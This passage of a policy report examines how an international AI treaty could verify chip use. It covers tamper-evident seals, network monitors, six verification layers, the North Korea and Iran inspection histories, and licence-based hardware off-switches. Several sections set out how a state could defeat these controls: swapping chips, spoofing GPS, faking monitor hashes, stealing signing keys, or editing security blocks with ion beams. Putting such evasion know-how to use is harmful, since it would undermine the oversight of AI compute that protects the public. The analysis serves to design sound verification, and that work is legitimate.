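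A host could swap its altered chips for unaltered ones before an inspection and swap them back afterwards. Unless it knows which chips the inspectors will sample, it needs a substitute for every altered chip. But a host with 1,000 unregistered, unaltered chips could cheat more easily by running the forbidden work on them in an undeclared building and leaving its declared chips alone.

Swapping makes more sense when the substitutes are worth much less than the originals, like the dummy servers in the Super Micro case. Inspectors should therefore check a chip's identity and also test whether it can do the work expected of its model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that an identity based on a private key or a PUF, which would be stronger than a serial number, would take one to three years to develop.

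The host also needs time to make the swap. Under the START treaties, the host had to stop moving missiles at a base once inspectors named it for a visit. A chip treaty could likewise bar the host from moving chips at a data centre once inspectors name it, with cameras on the exits. Inspectors could also visit several sites on the same day, so that the host couldn't show them the same clean chips twice.

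Chips in transit are harder to follow. Baker's comparison with nuclear treaties proposed GPS devices on the vehicles, but Johnston and colleagues had already shown how to fool GPS receivers with satellite simulators that anyone could buy or rent. The civilian signals they tested had no encryption or authentication. If a lorry arrives six hours late, inspectors can't rely on its GPS record of where it has been, so they would have to check the seals on its cargo and perhaps send a few of the chips to a laboratory.

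### How far the scaling argument goes

Ansari thinks tamper evidence is the right standard against states because laboratory attacks don't scale. Editing or probing thousands of chips one at a time would be economically implausible even for a highly capable attacker.

Ansari gives no figures for this, but a rough calculation shows where the argument is strong. Suppose one laboratory machine takes a week to alter one chip.

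| Violation | Chips to alter | Work for the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| A training run as large as Llama 3's | 16,384 | 315 machine-years |
| A smaller hidden run | 1,000 | 19 machine-years |
| GPT-3, trained over a year | 10 | 10 machine-weeks |
| Theft of one model | 1 | 1 machine-week |

The first violation would take 100 machines more than three years, by which time the chips would be nearly obsolete. A state with 20 machines could prepare the second within a year and could easily afford to. The argument is therefore strongest for the kind of activity Baker and colleagues want to verify, which uses thousands of chips for several months. It will weaken if developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, a trend Ansari discusses at length.

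The scaling argument doesn't apply to a class break that is quick to repeat. Installing the DDRop device took minutes per server. If a similar device could defeat a treaty chip's protection, and fitting it took ten minutes, one technician could treat the 125 servers that hold 1,000 chips in about 21 hours. The state would still have to open and repair any housings in the way, so the argument depends on both the seal being slow to repair and the chip being slow to alter. As Ansari's own description makes clear, the argument also doesn't cover supply-chain compromise, which leaves no cut housing to find.

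The argument also doesn't cover the theft of a model, which needs only one chip and which inspectors can't reverse even if they notice it. Ansari acknowledges that AI differs from nuclear material in this way, and adds that the largest models take up terabytes, which may make unauthorised copying somewhat easier to notice.

Petrie and Aarne set a similar standard, asking only that cheating not be worthwhile for most actors in most circumstances. They treat states under verification as covert adversaries, since a state that broke the rules openly would make verification unnecessary. A covert state has to worry about intelligence agencies, random inspections and tamper-evident packaging all at once.

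This aim is sensible for violations that do limited harm, but less reassuring if a single successful violation would be a disaster. The standard also depends on the quality of the inspecting side's intelligence, which a treaty can't guarantee.

### Watching the equipment all the time

Cankaya considers a more demanding violation, in which the host secretly uses an approved model for a forbidden purpose, such as an influence campaign. The host doesn't have to open or alter a chip to do this, so inspectors can't tell from an intact seal whether it has happened. Cankaya also assumes a worst-case host, a government that works with all of its companies and uses AI to improve its attacks.

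The proposed system therefore does most of its checking outside the AI chips. Devices on the network cables compute hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the data going in and out of the servers. Only the hashes leave the site. The inspecting side later picks some hashes at random, and the host must supply the matching data to an isolated set of computers in its own building. Each side's computer there reruns the work and checks it against the rules. The result leaves the building only if the computers' results match.

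A host that tampered with its AI chips would still have to get past these checks. Switching off the network devices would leave an obvious gap in the hashes, so the host would have to make the devices produce false hashes that still looked right when the inspecting side asked for the data.

This gives inspectors fewer devices to protect, but they have to protect them constantly. Cankaya wants continuous monitoring of the perimeter, the devices' cabling, everyone who enters the building, and what they touch. Sensors would monitor for suspicious radio or sound signals. Inspectors would check seals and simple optical parts at random, and could take those parts to a laboratory with almost no notice. Neither side would trust a chip made by the other, even after the most careful inspection. Seals and PUFs would still be useful, but never as the only defence.

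The case against relying on seals alone is convincing, especially given the Los Alamos results. A host that only has to defeat a seal can practice that one skill in private until it is good enough. If the seal is under a camera and next to a network device that checks the chip's traffic, the host has to defeat all three at once, every time.

The larger system's cameras and sensors also need protection from tampering. Cankaya published the design as a working draft and invited experts to find mistakes in it. The goal is to install it on existing hardware within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the hardware's cost and ideally less than 1%. For 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, 1% would be $30 million.

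Access may be a bigger obstacle than money. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would allow more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sites sensitive for national security. A military data centre would be such a site, but it is also one of the places where a state could gain most from cheating and where Cankaya's design would most need people to watch the equipment.

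### Spreading the burden over six layers

Baker and colleagues drew on 18 expert interviews and describe six largely independent layers of verification rather than relying on any one method. Each layer could verify compliance by itself if fully developed.

| Layer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the AI chip | Could reveal most about how the chip is used | Suppliers may be untrustworthy |
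| Devices that intercept network traffic | Could fit existing chips | The strongest versions need new hardware beside the chip |
| Analog sensors, such as power meters | Could fit existing chips | Probably need separate trusted computers to analyse the data |
| Whistleblower programmes | Simple and ready to use | Depend on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Simple, with precedents | Accomplices may lie well |
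| National intelligence | A state may be able to do it alone | Other countries find it hard to check |

Seals would support the layers here rather than form one of their own, for instance by protecting the servers and the devices attached to them. Baker and colleagues think that states will probably be able to circumvent the three technical layers until research and infrastructure advance substantially. A treaty signed soon would therefore depend heavily on whistleblowers, interviews and spies.

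If each of those three had a 50% chance of exposing a violation, and they failed independently, together they would expose it 87.5% of the time. But whistleblower programmes and interviews both fail when staff are loyal or frightened. Counting those two as one layer lowers the figure to 75%, and the Soviet case suggests that 50% is optimistic for a closed state.

The technical layers can share weaknesses too. A state that can corrupt one supplier may be able to alter both the AI chips and the devices that monitor them, which is why Cankaya wants the monitoring hardware to come from several separate supply chains. Power meters don't rely on the chips to report their own activity accurately, but they may not be precise enough to detect small violations. If 1,000 of a site's 100,000 chips do forbidden work while the host reports them idle, they add at most about 1% to the chips' total power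 use. Ordinary variation in the workload could hide that, so inspectors would have to find the violation through network traffic, the seals or an informant.

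## What happens after tampering is found or inspectors are expelled

Because a broken seal doesn't stop a training run, it helps only if inspectors find the break, show that it was deliberate, establish who was responsible, and get other governments to act before the violator has benefited from the violation. Each step takes time, and the host government can dispute each one. The host government can also end the process by expelling the inspectors, as North Korea has done twice.

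### From a mark to an accusation

A hairline crack that an inspector finds in a chip's housing could have come from heat rather than tampering, and a single flipped bit can make a chip return a signature that doesn't match the register. Cankaya points out that such a mismatch doesn't show whether the cause was an attack or a malfunction, and cites the overconfident claims about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical signs.

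One suspicious housing is weak evidence of cheating. If one housing in 1,000 has accidental marks, a sample of 300 has a 26% chance of containing a suspicious one at an honest site, and a 96% chance at a site where the host has tampered with 1,000 of 100,000 chips. If inspectors put the chance of cheating at 5% before the visit, finding a suspicious housing raises it only to 16%. Suspicious housings can then go to a laboratory, which in this example reports tool marks for 90% of deliberate cuts and 1% of accidental cracks. If it reports tool marks, the chance rises to about 95%. The 5%, 90% and 1% are invented, but with any similar figures the laboratory result matters far more than the first mark.

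This is why Cankaya asks for a graded investigation, though the proposal leaves the levels open and asks experts what would satisfy both parties. If a signature failed, inspectors could start by restarting the chip and having it sign again. If it failed again, they could measure the housing and compare the result with the register, then check the neighbouring chips, the camera footage and the repair log. After that, they could take the chip to a laboratory and interview the technicians who had access to it. Each level needs a deadline, because a host that wants to finish a forbidden run will dispute every step. A treaty could count a missed deadline as a violation in itself.

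Proof that a cut was deliberate doesn't show who ordered it. A government can blame a company, the company can blame an employee, and either can claim that a foreign agent made the cut to discredit it. Aarne and Petrie want a register partly because retaliation usually requires knowing which actor controls which devices. If the treaty makes each state answerable for every chip registered to it, inspectors don't have to work out who made the cut. This is harsh on a government deceived by one of its own companies, but it can open the site and help the investigation.

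### North Korea, 2002 and 2009

North Korea tampered with the IAEA's monitoring equipment openly, so nobody had to argue about whether it had happened. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, the country had frozen its plutonium programme at Yongbyon, where the IAEA kept seals and cameras. On 12 December 2002 North Korea announced that it would end the freeze and asked the agency to remove the equipment. From 21 December North Korean staff cut the seals and disabled the cameras themselves. The inspectors left on 31 December, and on 10 January 2003 North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

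The IAEA knew almost at once which seals were gone. Some had covered about 8,000 spent fuel rods containing roughly 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, enough for several bombs. After December no outsider could say where the rods were, and American visitors found the storage pond empty in January 2004. The IAEA's board referred the case to the UN Security Council in February 2003, but China resisted sanctions, the United States was preparing to invade Iraq, and Seoul lay within range of North Korean artillery. The Council imposed no sanctions over the nuclear programme until October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test and almost four years after its staff cut the seals.

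Inspectors returned in July 2007 to monitor a new shutdown. In April 2009 the Security Council condemned a North Korean rocket launch, and the next day North Korea told the inspectors to leave. They removed their seals, switched off their cameras and left by 16 April. North Korea conducted its second nuclear test on 25 May, 39 days after that date, and stronger sanctions followed on 12 June. In November 2010 North Korea showed American visitors a plant with about 2,000 uranium centrifuges, in a part of the Yongbyon site that inspectors had monitored until their expulsion.

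Tamper evidence worked very well in 2002. North Korea announced the tampering in advance, and it was detected immediately. But other governments had no response ready that they were willing to use.

### Iran since 2021

Iran cut back access more gradually. On 23 February 2021 it stopped applying the extra monitoring it had accepted in the 2015 nuclear deal. Many cameras kept running, but Iran held on to the recordings. Western powers planned a formal rebuke that September but dropped it after Iran agreed to prolong some of the monitoring, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Says IAEA Governors Must Help Send Strong Message to Iran*. When the IAEA's board did criticise Iran in June 2022, Iran removed 27 cameras and other equipment. IAEA director general Rafael Grossi warned that within three or four weeks inspectors would no longer be able to piece together what they had missed.

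Inspectors knew exactly which cameras in Iran were gone. The main loss was the record of how many centrifuges Iran was making, which restoring the cameras later could not recover. Inspectors could still measure the uranium itself, and in November 2024 the IAEA (2024) described the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz as still under regular inspection.

That ended in June 2025. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States later joined in. The IAEA estimated that Iran then had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, not far below weapons grade. UN sanctions returned in September.

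By November 2025 inspectors were back at many of the undamaged sites but not at the bombed ones, according to the IAEA (2025). A second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought more strikes on nuclear facilities (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). In June, after the two sides signed a memorandum on ending that war, Grossi said that inspections would go ahead (Reuters, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). In mid-September he said inspectors had had virtually no access for six months (Israel National News, *IAEA*, 2026).

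In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the previous quarter's only inspections were at the Bushehr power plant and that the highly enriched uranium remains unaccounted for. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling. Iran's ambassador answered that blaming Iran for the lost monitoring reverses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state outlet.

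Other governments did far more about Iran than they had about North Korea. The strikes of 2025 destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working. They also ended the inspections that had kept track of the uranium, so outsiders lost much of what they knew. An attack on a data centre could have the same effect. The host could report any number of chips as destroyed, and inspectors would have to dig through the rubble to check.

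### A month for plutonium, hours for a training run

The IAEA bases its timeliness goals on how long a state would need to turn diverted material into parts for a bomb. It aims to detect a diversion within one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium still in spent fuel, and one year for natural or low-enriched uranium.

For chips, the equivalent is the time needed to alter them plus the time needed to finish the forbidden work. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second. In a real training run it might reach perhaps 40% of that rate, or 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day, so a run at the limit would take about 29,000 chip-days. The last column is for a run the size of Llama 3's, about 3.8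 × 10^25 operations.

| H100 chips | Run at the treaty limit | Run the size of Llama 3's |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 188 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 110 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 11 days |

The first row shows the largest group of chips that the draft would allow outside monitored facilities. A one-month goal would be about right for a state that used 1,000 chips and far too slow for one that used 100,000. Newer chips shorten all of these times, and Nvidia's B200 is more than twice as fast as the H100. A state that already has a forbidden model can start running it the same day.

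A late response also achieves less than it would in the nuclear case, because nobody can confirm that a state has deleted every copy of a forbidden model. When South Africa gave up its bombs, inspectors could compare its uranium with its production records. But a state that promised to delete a model could keep a copy on a few hard drives.

### Ninety days from a clean inspection

Suppose inspectors check 300 of a site's 100,000 chips every month. Just after an inspection that finds no tampering, the host starts altering 1,000 chips for a run at the treaty limit. The durations are invented, except for the length of the run.

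| Day | What happens | Share of the run completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Inspectors find nothing wrong | – |
| 1–10 | The host alters 100 chips a day | – |
| 11 | Training starts | 0% |
| 30 | Inspectors find a suspicious housing | 66% |
| 32 | The chip reaches a laboratory | 72% |
| 40 | The laboratory reports tool marks | 100% |
| 54 | The host's two weeks to explain run out | 100% |
| 60 | Inspectors report a violation to the member states | 100% |
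| 90 | Sanctions begin | 100% |

In this example, the inspectors catch the tampering at the first opportunity (a 95% chance with this sample) and prove it in ten days, but sanctions still begin fifty days after the run ends. Thirty days is an optimistic estimate for governments to agree on sanctions. The IAEA's board took more than seven weeks just to refer North Korea to the Security Council, even though nobody disputed the facts.

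More frequent visits would help. If inspectors checked 300 chips every week, they would have about an 84% chance of sampling a tampered chip on day 7, when the host would have altered 600 chips but not yet begun training. But weekly visits would take more than four times as many inspectors.

A cheaper change is to stop the work before deciding whether the host is to blame. The treaty could let inspectors have the suspect chips switched off on day 30 until the laboratory reports, which would stop the run when it is two thirds complete. If the suspect chips are all in one hall of 1,000, ten days off costs an honest host about $480,000 at $2 per chip-hour. If accidental marks are as common as one in 1,000, this would happen three or four times a year, a modest expense for a site with $3 billion of chips. But the host may have scattered the altered chips, and switching off the whole site would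 cost $48 million each time. Inspectors would probably reserve that for a second mark or a bad laboratory result. If the host refused to switch anything off, its refusal would quickly settle the question of intent.

### Licences that run out

All of this still depends on the host letting inspectors in. With an operating licence, the chip stops when its permission expires, even if nobody can reach it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, by James Petrie, calls this a deadman's switch. It relies on expiry because an "off" signal can't reliably reach a chip that is in an unknown place, behind shielding and disconnected from the internet.

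Petrie would put thousands of small security blocks in each chip. Each block generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to the licence issuer. The issuer signs the number with a private key and returns it. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance, which falls by one with every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing some small, essential job, such as adding numbers or routing data. The owner can't reuse an old licence because the random number is new each time. The chip holds only the public key, so it contains no secret worth extracting. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of an H100.

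The allowance also resets to zero whenever the chip loses power. A state that expelled the inspectors and then unplugged its chips to move them or work on their circuits would lose any remaining allowance.

A country that left its chips running could use whatever time remained on their licences. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a network failure doesn't shut down honest users. But 100,000 H100s with one day left on their licences can do 3.5 × 10^24 operations, more than three times the draft treaty's limit. Licences would have to last less than seven hours to prevent this, and long network faults would then shut down honest users. A one-week licence would still stop a run as large as Llama 3's, which needs 11 days on the same chips. Petrie mentions, as future work, licences that are valid only for particular models or approved workloads. These would be a better remedy,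 because the remaining time would be of little use for a forbidden run.

Licences are also useful while the inspectors are still there. If a host says it has lost 400 chips in transit, the issuer can refuse to renew their licences without having to decide whether the host lied. Any chips the host secretly kept will soon stop working, and the refusal doesn't harm a host that really lost them. Aarne and Petrie suggest this as a way to rebuild confidence after chips go missing.

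### Thousands of engineers

A state that has expelled the inspectors is an overt adversary and no longer cares whether its tampering leaves marks. It can cut housings open, ruin chips and work around the clock. Petrie and Aarne imagine such a state assigning thousands of technical experts to look for flaws. They consider tamper evidence sufficient for verifying what chips have done, but think a promise about future use needs hardware that disables the chip before anyone can get around the rules. An off-switch meant to work when inspection fails therefore still needs the kind of tamper resistance that inspection was supposed to replace.

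Petrie's main answer to ion-beam editing is the large number of blocks an attacker would have to disable. Most common ion-beam machines can't edit circuits as fine as those on the most advanced chips. A state with a better machine that disabled one block a minute would need about a week for a chip with 10,000 blocks. If each edit had a one in 1,000 chance of ruining the chip, only about one chip in 22,000 would survive all 10,000 edits. If the chance were one in 10,000, about 37% would survive. The protection therefore depends heavily on how close the designer can put the security circuits to circuits the chip needs.

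A state would therefore look for a way to open all the blocks at once. It might steal the issuer's private key, find a mathematical weakness in the signature method, or discover a design error that lets data bypass the blocks. To limit the damage, Petrie proposes using different keys for different batches of chips, and putting several block designs with different signature methods on each chip. In one design, which uses no cryptography, each block shares 10,000 secret bits with the issuer and requires a different 50 of them every month. After recording five years of licences, an attacker would know roughly half the bits. They would still have to guess about 25 of the 50 bits in each new licence, which would take about a year at one guess per second.

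These calculations are for a chip that nobody has built. Petrie also focuses mainly on the threat from a secret private project with a billion dollars, and treats a state working openly as the more ambitious case.

### Enough resistance to outlast the response

The off-switch doesn't have to hold forever. It has to hold until other governments have responded, whether with sanctions, by cutting off supplies or by resuming their own AI programmes. In other words,

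time to unlock enough chips + time to finish the run > time to respond.

The state may have found its method years earlier, on smuggled or spare chips, so the designer can count only on the work each chip takes. Suppose the state unlocks u chips a day and puts each one to work immediately. After D days, the chips have done about u × D²/2 chip-days of work. A run of W chip-days therefore takes

D = √(2W/u)

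days. For the 29,000 chip-days of a run at the treaty limit:

| Chips unlocked per day | Days until the run is complete |
|---|---|
| 1 | 241 |
| 10 | 76 |
| 16 | 60 |
| 100 | 24 |

If governments need 60 days to respond, the hardware has to keep the state from successfully tampering with more than about 16 chips a day. If each machine takes a week per chip, reaching that rate would take more than 110 machines, even if no chips broke. If governments could respond within 30 days, the hardware could allow 64 chips a day. Governments that agree on their response in advance can act sooner, so they can accept chips with weaker tamper resistance.

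Without regular checks of the chip housings, a host state could secretly unlock its declared chips over several years and expel the inspectors once the last one was ready. The off-switches would then no longer work on those chips. With regular checks, the state risks being caught while the treaty is still in force. It can still build chips without off-switches if it has its own factories, but Aarne and Petrie expect that to be gradual enough for others to react.

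This combined design requires much less of the hardware than export enforcement does, because a smuggler may have years to work on a chip. But it fails if the state finds a flaw that lets it unlock every chip with a software change, because u then equals the entire stock.

### Who holds the switch

The states that would have to install off-switches will probably resist them most. Whoever issues the licences can stop another country's AI systems, including those that run hospitals or an army, and might use that power in a trade dispute. The usual proposed solution is to share the signing of licences. For example, three blocs, A, B and C, might share it, and A might then expel the inspectors.

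| Signatures needed | Effect on A | Danger to honest blocs |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | None, because A signs its own licences | Very little |
| Any two | Its chips stop unless B or C helps it | Two blocs can shut down the third |
| All three | Its chips stop if B or C refuses | Any bloc, including A, can shut down the others |

Aarne and Petrie suggest accepting a signature from any one of several major states, so that nobody loses their chips unless all of those states agree. This protects well against abuse but is useless against a major state that breaks the treaty. They also warn that if every state must sign, a state with a secret way to unlock its own chips could refuse to sign for everyone else and double its advantage. Requiring two signatures out of three looks like the best compromise. A treaty between only the United States and China would need a third signer for this, and Aarne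 and Petrie mention that smaller states could act together as a single signer.

The switch would also be less frightening if a chip whose licence ran out fell back to a basic mode that still allowed small computations or models already approved as safe. Hospitals could keep using their systems while large training runs stopped. Aarne and Petrie think such a mode would be very hard to build into early versions.

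The switch could also be sabotaged. If someone destroyed the issuer's keys, every chip that depended on them would eventually stop permanently, so Petrie wants encrypted backups in several countries. If the network failed for longer than a licence lasts, couriers could carry the random numbers and licences on storage devices. Operators of secretive sites may object to sending out any data, even the 10 kilobytes or so that Petrie expects, because a malicious chip could hide stolen information in numbers that are supposed to be random. One alternative design replaces the random numbers with a block's serial number and a counter. The host could predict these and check that no other data was leaving the site.

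Aarne and Petrie raise a less obvious objection, that locked chips could make a treaty less stable. If a state breaks an agreement that relies only on verification, the others can drop their own restraint the same day. If everyone's chips enforce the rules and one state has secretly learned to unlock its own, the others stay locked while it pulls ahead. In their simple model, breaking the agreement doesn't pay as long as

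value of winning the race × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance that the first to break out wins < 1,

where staying in the agreement is worth 1. If winning is worth 1.5 and an unrestrained race has a 10% chance of catastrophe, the agreement holds until the first to break out has about a 74% chance of winning. Quick detection keeps that chance near 50%, while a secret unlocking method could push it well above 74%.

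They therefore expect agreements based on verification to be more stable overall, but warn that such an agreement could collapse into a very fast race because everyone's chips would become unrestricted at once. Requiring signatures from only two of the three parties would reduce the first problem, because B and C could lift each other's limits as soon as they were sure that A had broken out. They would still need to detect the breakout, and if A had unlocked its chips without expelling the inspectors, they would again be relying on those inspectors to find it.
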